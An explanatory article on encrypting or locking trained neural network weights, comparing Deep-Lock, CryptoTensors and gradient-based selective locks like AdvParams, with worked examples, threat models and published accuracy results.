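# Encrypting a trained neural network's weights: what it protects and what it costs at inference

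## What does it mean to lock a trained model, and against whom?

A neural network's output depends on its input, its architecture, and its weights. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and the operations inside them, and the weights, also called parameters, are a large set of numbers that the network combines with the input. Training sets the weights and normally leaves the architecture fixed. Locking a trained model means encrypting some or all of its weights, or altering them in a way that only a secret key can undo, so that the model gives useless output until someone with the key restores them. This is meant to let the owner put the model file in places they don't control without giving others use of the model.

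Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that in early 2023 a 4chan user posted a download of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests, but these cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy of unencrypted weights can run them.

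### What a weight file holds

Safetensors, a file format that the model-hosting company Hugging Face released in 2022, is now one of the most common ways to publish large language models. According to the documentation of Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header is readable text that lists every tensor (an array of numbers, typically one weight matrix) with its name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is the numbers, packed end to end. A single matrix of 151,936 by 1,024 entries, at two bytes per entry, takes up about 300 MiB. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 399 tensors.

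*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains that the safetensors format admits only numeric information and excludes both executable code and the model architecture. Someone who finds a weight file therefore still needs the architecture to run it, but that is usually easy to get. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, observe that most industrial applications reuse published architectures and differ only in their parameters. Where the architecture is secret, the tensor names and shapes in the file's header reveal much of it.

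The thief avoids the expense of training. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are estimates from 2024, but the exact ratio hardly matters, because reproducing the weights takes data, computing power and expertise on a scale few organisations have, while using them takes rented hardware.

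A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban accounts, but it also loses this control when someone else has the weights and runs them on their own hardware. The safeguards trained into the weights do not hold either. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls them "effectively meaningless" once the weights are public. A smaller loss is that access to the weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

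### Storage, delivery and use

Weights pass through three stages. In storage, they are kept on a disk belonging to the owner, a backup service or a customer. In delivery, they are sent to wherever the model will run, usually by download but sometimes preinstalled on a device. In use, they are held in the memory of a processor or graphics card, which multiplies them with the input.

Encrypting the model file itself protects it both in storage and in transit, whereas an encrypted disk protects it only on that disk and an encrypted connection only while it is being sent. In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the Safetensors format in this way and argue that an owner could put the encrypted file on a public model hub while keeping the model confidential. The key has to be sent separately, and only to authorised users.

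File encryption does not protect a model while it is in use. Ordinary hardware computes on plaintext, so the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run. Zhu and colleagues' software decrypts each tensor on first access and keeps the plaintext in memory so that later accesses need no further decryption, a method called decryption at load. The alternative is decryption per query, which decrypts the parameters again for every input. This leaves less plaintext in memory between queries, but the weights must still be readable during multiplication.

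Candidates for closing that gap include a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on ciphertext. RAND lists confidential computing, the general name for the hardware approach, among its urgent recommendations to frontier AI developers, but concedes that it is harder to implement than the others. Hardware isolation has the opposite weakness to file encryption. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that it protects the model where it runs but not a working copy that has left that place.

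### Keys and ciphers

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. The key is a number, typically 128 or 256 random bits long. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. Against a good cipher, that attacker can do no better than try keys one by one, and even a 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, too many for any computer to get through.

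AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the standard symmetric cipher, so the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. It scrambles each 16-byte block in at least ten rounds. A typical round replaces each byte with another value, moves and mixes the bytes across the block, and combines the result with bits derived from the key using XOR. XOR compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. Decryption depends on the fact that applying XOR twice with the same bits restores the original. For example, 1100 XOR 1010 gives 0110, and 0110 XOR 1010 gives 1100.

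The byte-swapping step uses a fixed table called the S-box, which replaces each of the 256 possible byte values with another, so 83 always becomes 237, for instance. This destroys the simple arithmetic relationship that would otherwise connect plaintext, key and ciphertext. The table hides nothing by itself, because it is public and anyone can read it backwards.

Each AES round needs its own key, which the key schedule derives from a single master key. A 128-bit master key yields eleven round keys of 16 bytes each. The procedure is also public, so anyone with the master key can derive all the round keys. Some model locks, including Deep-Lock, use the S-box and key schedule from AES without the rest of the cipher. Cryptographers' confidence in AES applies to the whole cipher with all its rounds, so it does not extend to a scheme just because that scheme uses parts of AES.

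Plain encryption hides data but does not detect tampering. Authenticated encryption does both. AES-GCM, the most familiar example, computes a short tag from the ciphertext and the key. The software recomputes the tag at decryption and rejects the data if the two tags differ, as they almost certainly will if an attacker has changed even one bit. This matters for a model file because an attacker might want to corrupt the weights rather than read them.

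Zhu and colleagues encrypt each selected tensor with AES-GCM under its own random key, encrypt those keys under a single master key, and store the encrypted keys and authentication tags in the file's header. A digital signature protects the header against changes. The header stays readable because existing tools need the tensor names, shapes and positions in it to load a model piece by piece. An ordinary Safetensors loader can therefore open the file, but it reads the encrypted tensors as ciphertext. This hides the values of the weights but leaves the general structure of the network visible, which is reasonable if the architecture was already public.

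### Three adversaries

The **thief** has the complete locked file and no key. Researchers generally assume, prudently, that the thief also knows the architecture and the locking method. Wang and colleagues also assume the thief has computing power, a limited amount of data resembling the training data, and freedom to modify the stolen model in any way. The thief succeeds by obtaining a model that performs about as well as the original, whether by recovering the key or the weights or by retraining the locked model until it works again without either. A retrained model should be compared with one the thief could have trained from scratch on the same data. If the two perform equally well, the stolen file gave the thief no advantage. Zhu and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an adversary without the key should be unable to recover any meaningful content or use the model at all.

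The **licensed user** has paid for the model and runs it on a device they control, where software decrypts the weights with the model owner's permission. This user wants to keep using the model after the licence ends, run more copies than they paid for, or resell it. They succeed if they obtain a plaintext copy of the weights or a key that works outside the intended device, and neither requires breaking the cipher.

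People with legitimate access sometimes leak models. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's models, VentureBeat reported. Encrypting the file would not have prevented this if the employee could reach the key or the decrypted weights.

The **operator** runs a machine that hosts someone else's model. This could be a cloud provider or a company with a supplier's system in its server room. The operator may have no right to use the model and no key of their own, but they control the operating system, the storage and the physical hardware, and the owner's key has to reach that hardware for the model to work. The operator succeeds by reading the weights or the key from the machine while the model keeps serving users normally, and the owner may never find out. A customer who runs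 a licensed model in their own data centre is both a licensed user and an operator.

Most research on locks focuses on the thief. Alam and Mukhopadhyay assume that the adversary knows everything except the key, and for deployed devices they suggest keeping the key in a security chip that the adversary cannot read. Zhu and colleagues trust the server that distributes keys and leave its protection out of scope. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that break the hardware holding the key. These assumptions are sensible ways to limit a paper, but they exclude most of the attacks a licensed user or an operator would try, so a lock that holds up in such a study has been tested only against the thief.

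Someone without access to the weight file can still imitate a model by sending it many queries and training a copy on the answers. Alam and Mukhopadhyay call this model stealing and treat it as a separate problem. Encrypting the weights does not prevent it, because the imitator works from the model's correct outputs.

### Locks built in during training, and watermarks

Encrypting a model after training is one of several ways to make it depend on a secret. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extrinsic methods, which add protection such as encryption from outside the network, from intrinsic methods, which embed the lock in the model during training.

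Shuffled inputs are the simplest intrinsic lock. The owner divides each training image into blocks, shuffles the pixels within each block in an order determined by the key, and trains the network on the results. The trained network works only on images shuffled the same way. Passport locks add layers whose scaling factors depend on a secret input, called the passport, and the network learns to rely on them. Sign-flipping hardware keys assign one bit to each neuron, and if the bit is 1, the hardware reverses the sign of the neuron's sum before passing it on. The owner trains the network with these reversals in place, so hardware without the key produces the wrong signs.

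In all of these methods, the weights are trained for one key, so changing it means retraining the model. But Sutton and colleagues point out that a lock inside the model still works when an adversary gains access to the hardware, whereas encrypted weights lose their protection once decrypted. That advantage is smaller against a licensed user, whose device has to apply the secret to every input and may reveal it.

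The boundary between the two families is not always clear. Sutton and colleagues' own lock edits a few weights of a finished network so that it performs badly unless a small patch appears in the corner of the input image. This requires no retraining, but it doesn't encrypt anything either. Wang and colleagues likewise use "key" for a set of removed weight values and their positions, and they warn that it is not a key in the cryptographic sense.

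A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that lets the owner show later that a suspicious copy came from them. Zhu and colleagues call watermarking passive because it may help detect theft but cannot stop anyone from using or sharing the model. The leaked Mistral model, for example, still ran despite its watermark.

Locking a model after training requires no change to the training process. An owner can encrypt the parameters of any existing model, even if its training data are no longer available. Correct decryption restores the original weights exactly, so the model loses no accuracy and there is no risk of the unnoticed changes in behaviour that retraining can cause. The owner can also encrypt each customer's copy under a different key and, if one key leaks, lock the same model again under a new one.

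An owner can re-lock a model with a new key without retraining it, but may have to deliver the model to users again. Wang and colleagues consider repeatedly redistributing whole networks a serious burden for owners who update their models weekly or even daily. Even after the key changes, anyone who kept the old file and the old key still has a working model.

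## How can every parameter be encrypted?

Full encryption covers every weight in the model and can be applied either to the numbers themselves or to the file that stores them. Deep-Lock, which Alam and Mukhopadhyay published in 2020, replaces each weight with another number, so the result still has the form of a working network. CryptoTensors, an extended Safetensors format from Zhu and colleagues, encrypts the bytes that store the weights, as with any other data.

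### Deep-Lock, weight by weight

The owner trains the network as usual and then picks a master key. A key schedule expands the master key into working keys, one for each weight. Software then locks every weight with the same formula:

w′<sub>i</sub> = Sbox[w<sub>i</sub> ⊕ k<sub>i</sub>]

Here w<sub>i</sub> is a weight written out in bits, k<sub>i</sub> is its working key, and ⊕ stands for XOR. The software XORs the weight with its key, passes the result through the AES S-box, reads the new bits as a number, and writes that number where the old weight was. Unlocking runs the steps in reverse:

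w<sub>i</sub> = InvSbox[w′<sub>i</sub>] ⊕ k<sub>i</sub>

InvSbox reverses the S-box lookup. Both formulas take one weight at a time and don't use information about layers or training data, so they apply to any network.

*Preventing AI Misuse*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the key schedule as a compromise between an independent random key for every weight and a single key for all of them. Independent keys would take a lot of memory. If each key were as long as its weight, the keys would take up as much space as the model, and the owner would have to deliver them and keep them secret. A single key would be tiny, but the review describes it as easier to guess or bypass. With a 128-bit key, the main danger is repetition rather than guessing, because equal weights would become equal ciphertexts throughout the model, and anyone who worked out the key for one weight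 would have it for all of them. With a key schedule, the device stores only the master key and computes the rest.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay contrast Deep-Lock with the product keys that protect ordinary software. A program with a product key checks the key and then runs, so an attacker who removes the check gets the whole product. Deep-Lock has no check to remove, because it uses the key to compute the weights. Their design decrypts the weights for each query, and the user supplies the master key each time. The formulas would work equally well with decryption at load.

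### One weight, worked through

Alam and Mukhopadhyay do not specify how their networks store numbers, so suppose they use 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format for training. In this format, 0.5 is stored as four bytes, written 3F 00 00 00 in hexadecimal. Suppose also that the working key for this weight is 2B 7E 15 16, the first four bytes of an example key from the AES standard. The S-box replaces one byte at a time, so the weight needs four lookups.

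| Step | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weight 0.5 | 3F | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| The working key | 2B | 7E | 15 | 16 |
| After XOR | 14 | 7E | 15 | 16 |
| After the S-box | FA | F3 | 59 | 47 |

Read as a floating-point number, FAF35947 is about −6.3 × 10<sup>35</sup>. With the right key, the inverse table turns FAF35947 back into 147E1516, and XOR with the key returns 3F000000, which is exactly 0.5. (Three bytes of the weight were zero, so after the XOR step the key itself shows through in those positions. Anyone can undo the S-box, which gives an attacker who knows some of the weights an obvious place to start.)

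Decrypting with a wrong key still cancels the S-box and its inverse, leaving the original weight XORed with the difference between the two keys. The damage therefore depends on how much the keys differ. The key AB7E1516 differs from the right one in a single bit and turns 0.5 into −0.5. A random guess usually gets about half the bits wrong and produces a number unrelated to the original.

The locked value is so large because of its exponent. A 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, and 23 for the significant digits. The exponent sets the power of two to multiply by, which is 2<sup>−1</sup> for 0.5 and 2<sup>118</sup> for the locked value. Trained weights are mostly small, so their exponents fall in a narrow range. Random bits would spread the exponents evenly over the whole range, so about half of the locked weights would have a magnitude above 1,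 and many would be extremely large.

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If one weight is around 10<sup>35</sup>, rounding erases the contributions of the ordinary weights. The next layer multiplies this sum by weights that may be just as large. The product soon exceeds 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, the largest number the format can hold, and the computer records it as infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", a code for undefined results, and any sum that includes it is also undefined.

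About one in 256 random 32-bit patterns stands for infinity or "not a number", so some 340 weights in the smallest network that Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested would take one of these values when locked. Some software alters the bits of a "not a number" value when it converts it to another format, and the right key would then no longer restore the weight. A careful implementation therefore moves locked weights as raw bits.

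### Whole numbers instead of floats

*NN-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2022) is an extended journal version of the scheme. In a Japanese student project, *画像分類モデル保護手法のFPGA実装と検証*, 小俣 (2025) later rebuilt it in software and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. This version stores each weight in one byte, as a whole number from −128 to 127. Rounding weights this coarsely, called quantisation, is a common way to shrink a model.

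Infinities cannot occur in this format. With the key byte 2B, a weight of 5 becomes 49 and a weight of −5 becomes 112. Both results are ordinary weight values, but they are wrong, and the signs and relative sizes that training produced are lost. When a whole layer's weights are wrong in this way, its sums have almost nothing to do with the input, and the next layer applies its own wrong weights to those sums.

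### Accuracy with the right key and the wrong one

Alam and Mukhopadhyay locked three small image classifiers. Each had two or four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by two fully connected layers, which combine those patterns to classify the image. The researchers measured each network's accuracy before locking, then tested the locked network with the right master key and with 100 random wrong keys.

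| Images | Weights in the network | Accuracy before locking | Right key | Wrong key (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 86,166 | 99.22% | 99.22% | 9.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 180,438 | 90.99% | 90.99% | 10.47% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,250,858 | 77.78% | 77.78% | 9.97% |

All three collections have ten categories, so random guessing scores about 10%. With a wrong key, the networks did no better than that.

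Accuracy with the right key matches accuracy before locking, as expected, because unlocking restores every bit. Any difference would have meant a bug. The wrong-key results are more informative, but they come from random keys, so they only show what happens when someone guesses blindly. They don't cover an attacker who has part of the key or a key that is nearly right.

A network whose outputs are all undefined will typically give the same answer to every image. The standard test sets for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have equally many images in each category, so such a network would score exactly 10% whatever the key. If Alam and Mukhopadhyay used those test sets, the averages of 10.47% and 9.97% suggest that at least some of the locked networks gave varied answers. Their networks may have stored weights in a format other than 32-bit floats.

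小俣's software version encrypted a two-layer MNIST network with 406,528 one-byte weights. Accuracy again stayed the same with the right key and collapsed with a wrong one, so encryption doesn't need to produce enormous values to ruin a network's accuracy.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay describe their test models as industry-scale, but the largest has only 1.25 million weights, compared with about 8 billion in Qwen3-8B. The largest model's CIFAR-10 accuracy was also modest for 2020, when an unlocked network in another experiment described in *Preventing AI Misuse* reached 95.45% on the same dataset. The review lists small networks and small datasets among the common weaknesses of research on model locks. These weaknesses matter less for the basic claim, since a larger network has more layers for the errors to pass through and there is no obvious reason why it would tolerate scrambled weights better.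 They matter more for the claim that a locked model resists retraining, because that depends on how much a thief can learn from the available data.

### Too few keys to go round

Deep-Lock needs a working key for every weight, and standard AES supplies far too few. The eleven round keys from a 128-bit master key total 44 four-byte words, enough for 44 floating-point weights, but the smallest test network has 86,166 weights.

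Alam and Mukhopadhyay write that the schedule generates different keys for each parameter, but they do not explain how they extended it. *Preventing AI Misuse* complains about exactly this kind of gap and asks researchers to report how they generate and apply their keys. 小俣's version of NN-Lock simply goes through the eleven round keys in rotation and starts again when they run out. The rule may be 小俣's own rather than part of the original design. (The report's indexing formula, as printed, would skip most of the weights, so it is not a reliable guide to the details.)

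Under that rule, the schedule supplies 176 key bytes for 406,528 one-byte weights, so each key byte is used for about 2,300 weights. The same rule applied to Deep-Lock's CIFAR-10 network, with four-byte weights, would use each key word about 28,000 times. This reuse brings back much of the repetition the key schedule was meant to avoid. All the weights that share a key byte go through the same fixed substitution, which gives an attacker a way to recover the keys.

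Counter mode, which has existed for decades, is a better way to stretch the master key. The software runs the full AES cipher on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses the outputs as working keys. This produces as many key bits as needed, and they look random to anyone without the master key. A version of Deep-Lock that used counter mode would not have this weakness. It would also not need the S-box after the XOR step, because the security would come from the cipher that generated the keys.

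### Moving weights instead of changing them

Some encryption methods keep every weight's value and change only its position. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed Chaotic Weights, which swaps the weights' positions using a chaotic map, a formula whose results change greatly when its settings change slightly. The settings serve as the key, and running the map backwards returns the weights to their original positions.

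Shuffling works because a weight's effect depends on which input it multiplies. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1 and receives the inputs 1, 0 and 1. Its sum is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the lock rearranges the weights to 0.1, 0.9 and −0.8, the same inputs give 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The values are the same, only in a different order, so someone glancing at the file would notice nothing odd.

Rearranging the weights leaves more information in the file than encrypting them does. A thief can still read every value and see how the values are distributed, which a good cipher would prevent. The thief may not need the exact original order either. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's outputs if the connections to the next layer are reordered to match. A scheme that moves whole neurons therefore works only because the layers no longer match, and a thief who finds any matching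 arrangement has a working model. Moving individual weights is harder to undo in this way.

### Encrypting the model file

CryptoTensors uses AES-GCM, which is counter mode with an authentication tag added, with a 256-bit key. Like Deep-Lock, it XORs the weights with bits derived from a secret key. Deep-Lock takes those bits from the AES key schedule, which is meant only to feed the cipher's own rounds, whereas AES-GCM generates them with the complete cipher. Each 16-byte block is XORed with different bits, even though a 300 MiB weight matrix has nearly 20 million blocks.

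This holds only if software never encrypts two pieces of data with the same key and the same starting value, called an initialisation vector. The vector doesn't have to be secret, but if it repeats under one key, an attacker can XOR the two ciphertexts and get the XOR of the two plaintexts. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by giving each tensor its own random key and its own initialisation vector.

To save a model, the owner chooses a master key, a pair of signing keys, a list of tensors to encrypt (which can include all of them), and a set of access rules. The software encrypts each listed tensor with a separate data key, then encrypts, or wraps, the data keys with the master key. The owner distributes only the master key. Replacing it requires rewrapping a few hundred short data keys and signing a new header, but not re-encrypting gigabytes of tensors.

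The format stores everything new in four fields, in the part of the Safetensors header reserved for metadata:

- `__crypto_keys__` identifies the master key and the signing key and says where software can find them, which may be a local file, a web address, or a key broker (a server that hands out keys under set conditions).
- `__encryption__` holds the wrapped data key for each encrypted tensor, along with the initialisation vectors and authentication tags.
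- `__policy__` holds the access rules.
- `__signature__` holds a digital signature over the rest of the header.

Encryption in counter mode doesn't change the length of the data, and the tags and initialisation vectors are stored in the header. Each encrypted tensor therefore takes up as much room in the body as before, and software can find it in the usual way. The new header fields add about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 99 KB for Qwen3-8B, which has 399 tensors and around 15 GiB of weights.

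Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can also run encrypted models, but Zhu and colleagues note that both require particular file formats and the vendor's own software. CryptoTensors works with unmodified versions of Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models.

### From locked file to loaded model

The software reads the header first. If there is no `__crypto_keys__` field, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors. Otherwise it fetches the key for checking the signature and confirms that the header hasn't been altered. The header also contains the key's location, so the signature is useful only if there is an independent reason to trust that location. Without one, an attacker could rewrite the header, sign it with a new key, and point to that key.

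The loading software next evaluates the local access rules on the user's machine. These might require a particular device, or attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about the code it is running. If a key broker holds the master key, the software sends the header and its measurements of the machine to the broker. The broker checks the signature and applies the remote access rules before it releases the key.

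The remote rules are harder to get around than the local ones. A user who has the master key in a local file can write a loader that ignores the local rules, because the encryption doesn't depend on them. With the remote rules, a broker that refuses a request keeps the key. But the broker has to rely on what the user's machine reports, unless the evidence comes from hardware that the user can't imitate. Once the broker has released the master key, anyone who keeps a copy can ignore the rules.

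Once it has the master key, the software can decrypt each tensor on first access. This lazy decryption helps when a program needs only some of the tensors, for example because a large model is split across several machines. The smallest unit it can decrypt safely is a whole tensor, because the authentication tag covers the entire tensor. To use a few rows of a matrix, the software must first authenticate the whole matrix.

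### What the header still reveals

A reader can learn a fair amount about the model from the tensor names, shapes and number types in the readable header. The names usually include layer numbers, so a reader can count the layers. A tensor of 151,936 by 1,024 at the input of a language model indicates a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each represented by 1,024 numbers. Someone who knows the open models will recognise Qwen3-0.6B from these dimensions. It is the smallest of the Qwen3 models that Zhu and colleagues used in their tests.

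This could be a serious leak for a company that built its model from scratch on a secret design. The architecture of a fine-tuned open model was never secret, but a thief can probably learn from the header which open model the company started from. The thief can then download that model for free and lacks only the company's additions. Those additions may be the valuable part if they come from medical records or legal files, which Zhu and colleagues include among their examples of sensitive training data.

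The new fields also reveal which tensors the owner chose to encrypt, the address of the key broker, and the conditions for getting a key. An attacker could use this information to decide which server to attack or which kind of device to imitate. Owners who consider this too much disclosure can encrypt the whole file, including the header. Users would then have to decrypt the whole file before loading any part of it, and a model hub could not display even basic facts about the model.

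### Wrong answers or an error message

A Deep-Lock model still runs with the wrong key. The locked weights are numbers in the right places, so the software loads them and computes an answer, which is wrong about nine times out of ten. CryptoTensors produces an error instead, because its wrapped data keys have authentication tags too, and the software detects the wrong key before decrypting any weights.

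If an ordinary Safetensors loader, which ignores the tags, opens the encrypted file, the resulting network is as useless as a locked Deep-Lock model, and for the same reason. A thief could also write a decryption program that skips the tag check, but with the wrong key it would only turn the encrypted bytes into other random-looking bytes. Alam and Mukhopadhyay's objection to product keys therefore does not apply to authenticated encryption, because removing the check does not help the attacker.

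The difference matters little to a thief, who can recognise a wrong key from an error message or, with Deep-Lock, by testing the network on a handful of labelled images. A network guessing at random among ten categories has a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of getting 20 images in a row right, while the unlocked MNIST network would do it most of the time. In both cases, the number of possible keys stops the thief from guessing the right one.

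Legitimate users have much more reason to care, because a mistyped key, an outdated key or a damaged download will make a Deep-Lock model fail without warning. 小俣 envisions using NN-Lock in driver-assistance systems, and a car that misreads its camera images because of a wrong key is more dangerous than one that reports a fault and hands over to the driver. *Preventing AI Misuse* likewise calls for locks that do better than generate incorrect predictions, for example by stopping, which authenticated encryption already provides, and asking for human feedback.

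Deliberate tampering is also easier with Deep-Lock. The scheme encrypts each byte separately and has no tag, so an attacker who changes one byte of the locked file changes only one byte of one weight. Without the key, the attacker can't choose the new value. But they can damage selected layers, or copy in weights from an older version of the model locked under the same key, and the software will accept the result. With AES-GCM, any such change to a tensor causes an error when the software decrypts it.

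In a comment under *Preventing AI Misuse*, a reader asks how any of these schemes improves on simply encrypting the weights when they are not in use. It is hard to see how Deep-Lock does. Its only distinguishing feature is that it decrypts the weights anew for every query, and an owner could do the same with a standard cipher, AES-GCM, which would also provide a sound source of key bits, protection against tampering, and a clear error when something goes wrong.

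## Is it enough to encrypt only a few parameters?

Selective encryption changes only the weights whose loss damages the model most. Altering a few dozen weights can make an image classifier with millions of weights no better than guessing. A thief then can't use the stolen file as it is, but can still read nearly all of the model.

One reason to change so few weights is to limit wear on the hardware. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes an encryption method for chips that multiply inside the memory that stores the weights. This memory keeps its contents when the power goes off, so someone who steals the device can read the model from it. It also wears out, typically after a million to ten billion writes, and encrypting or decrypting a weight takes one write each time. VGG-16, an image classifier,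 has about 138 million weights. Encrypting all of them whenever the device goes to sleep would be slow and could shorten the chip's life.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, extend the argument to ordinary computers. They consider the overhead of encrypting every weight unacceptable but give no timings. They also list a small key as an advantage of their lock, and it is small compared with the keys of locks that store a large share of the original weights. But a standard cipher can protect a model of any size with a 32-byte key, so the better argument for selective encryption is that there is less to decrypt.

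### One weight in a two-layer network

Suppose a small network has to decide which half of a picture is brighter. Its inputs are the brightness of the left half, a, and of the right half, b. The first layer has two neurons, which replace negative results with zero:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, a − b)  
h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, b − a)

The second layer combines them into a score, 1 × h<sub>1</sub> + (−1) × h<sub>2</sub>. A positive score means "left" and a negative score means "right". The network correctly classifies a picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, which scores 0.7, and one with a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, which scores −0.3.

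Changing the first weight of the second layer from 1 to −1 makes the scores −0.7 and −0.3, so the network answers "right" to both pictures. It can no longer answer "left" to any picture, because neither term in the score can be positive. If half the pictures are brighter on the left, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, the same as random guessing. The other five weights are still correct, and the new value looks normal because the layer already contained a −1.

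Most changes would have had a much smaller effect. Lowering the same weight from 1 to 0.8 reduces the first score to 0.56, and the output is still "left". To change the output, the encryption has to change the right weight far enough in the right direction.

### Choosing weights by their gradient

Testing weights one at a time would take too long in a real network. Cai and colleagues calculate that even testing VGG-16's weights in groups of 1,000, with 50,000 images per test at 200 images per second, would take about 399 days.

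The gradient gives an estimate for every weight at once. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are, and the gradient holds one value per weight, which tells how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. Training uses it to lower the loss. A selective lock uses it to raise the loss instead. If g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for weight i and δ<sub>i</sub> is a small shift in that weight, then

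change in loss ≈ g<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>δ<sub>2</sub> + …

Encryption that shifts only a few weights, each by the same amount, does the most damage when it shifts the weights whose gradients have the largest absolute values, each in the direction of its gradient. Researchers had already used the same method on inputs to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misreads them.

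Changing a few weights can greatly reduce an image classifier's accuracy, for two reasons. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one wrong weight causes errors everywhere. These errors then pass through the later layers and tend to grow. When Cai and colleagues altered more and more weights per layer in three versions of ResNet, a common family of image classifiers, the deepest version lost accuracy fastest. VGG-16 kept more of its accuracy than ResNet-18, which has about as many layers but only a tenth of the weights.

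### The AdvParams method

The owner chooses some convolutional and fully connected layers at random and collects a small set of labelled images. Xue and colleagues used 300, less than 1% of each training set. The software then works through the chosen layers:

1. It runs the images through the network and computes the loss. If the loss is above a set threshold, the model is locked and the process ends.
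2. Otherwise, it computes the gradient for every weight in the current layer and picks the weight with the largest absolute value.
3. It shifts that weight in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the new value falls outside the layer's normal range, the software clips it to the nearest limit and doesn't change that weight again.
5. It goes back to step 1, moving on to the next layer after a fixed number of rounds.

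The size of the shift depends on the smallest and largest weights in the layer:

shift = θ × sign(gradient) × (max − min)

The limits lie slightly inside the same range, at min + α(max − min) and max − α(max − min). Xue and colleagues set θ to 0.07 and α to a value between 0.03 and 0.05, so each step moves a weight by 7% of the range and no altered weight reaches the minimum or maximum.

In the second layer of the brightness network, with the two pictures above as the labelled set, the range is 2, so each step is 0.14, and with α at 0.05 the limits are −0.9 and 0.9. (This assumes the software measures the range only once, at the start, which matters in a layer of two weights but hardly at all in a layer of thousands.) With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the gradients are about −0.12 for the first weight and 0.06 for the second. The software therefore lowers the first weight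 from 1 to 0.86. That weight keeps the larger gradient in later rounds, so after eight steps it is −0.12. The network now answers "right" to everything. The loss has risen from 0.48 to 0.65, so a threshold of 0.64 would end the process here.

The secret key is a list of positions and shifts. Here, its only entry is a shift of −1.12 to the first weight in the second layer. To unlock the model, the user's software subtracts each shift from the weight at that position, and −0.12 − (−1.12) gives 1 again. If clipping shortened a shift, the key has to record the shortened value. Floating-point addition rounds, so a restored weight may differ from the original in its last digit. An XOR lock avoids this error, though a difference that small shouldn't affect accuracy.

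### What a few dozen weights did

Xue and colleagues tested the method on clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with a different type of network for each.

| Images and network | Weights altered | Share of all weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy when locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, DenseNet | 23 of 329,677 | 0.00698% | 91.01% | 10.36% |
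| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 47 of 850,864 | 0.00552% | 92.02% | 10.86% |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 48 of 23,398,080 | 0.000205% | 94.85% | 6.94% |

Their two headline figures, 23 weights and 0.000205% of all weights, come from different networks. The traffic-sign network needed the most altered weights, and these are a tiny share of its total only because the network is so large.

The first two networks did about as well as random guessing among ten categories. The traffic-sign task has 43 categories, so random guessing would score about 2.3%, and the locked network did slightly better. Some signs are much more common than others, and a network that repeatedly predicted a common one would get a similar result.

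The networks also became confidently wrong. The loss thresholds were 15 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for the other two. A network that gave ten categories equal chances would have a loss of only 2.3, while a loss of 12 means giving the correct answer a probability of about six in a million. Lower thresholds gave less protection. At a threshold of 1, the networks were still 61% to 69% accurate, and accuracy stopped falling once the threshold reached about 12.

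The choice of layer can matter more than the number of weights. Locking only the first layer of the traffic-sign network cut its accuracy to 12.64%, but locking any one of the other seven layers hardly affected it. When Xue and colleagues locked only layer 22 of the CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell to 9.63%. Because the method picks layers at random, an owner could draw a poor set, finish all the rounds without reaching the threshold, and be left with a model that still works. An owner should measure the locked model's accuracy before releasing it.

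### Twenty weights per layer

Cai and colleagues' earlier method, sparse fast gradient encryption, is simpler. It computes the gradients once, over a whole validation set, and picks the N weights with the largest gradients in each layer. It then shifts each weight by the same amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. To avoid altering too much of a small layer, it changes at most 0.1% of any layer's weights.

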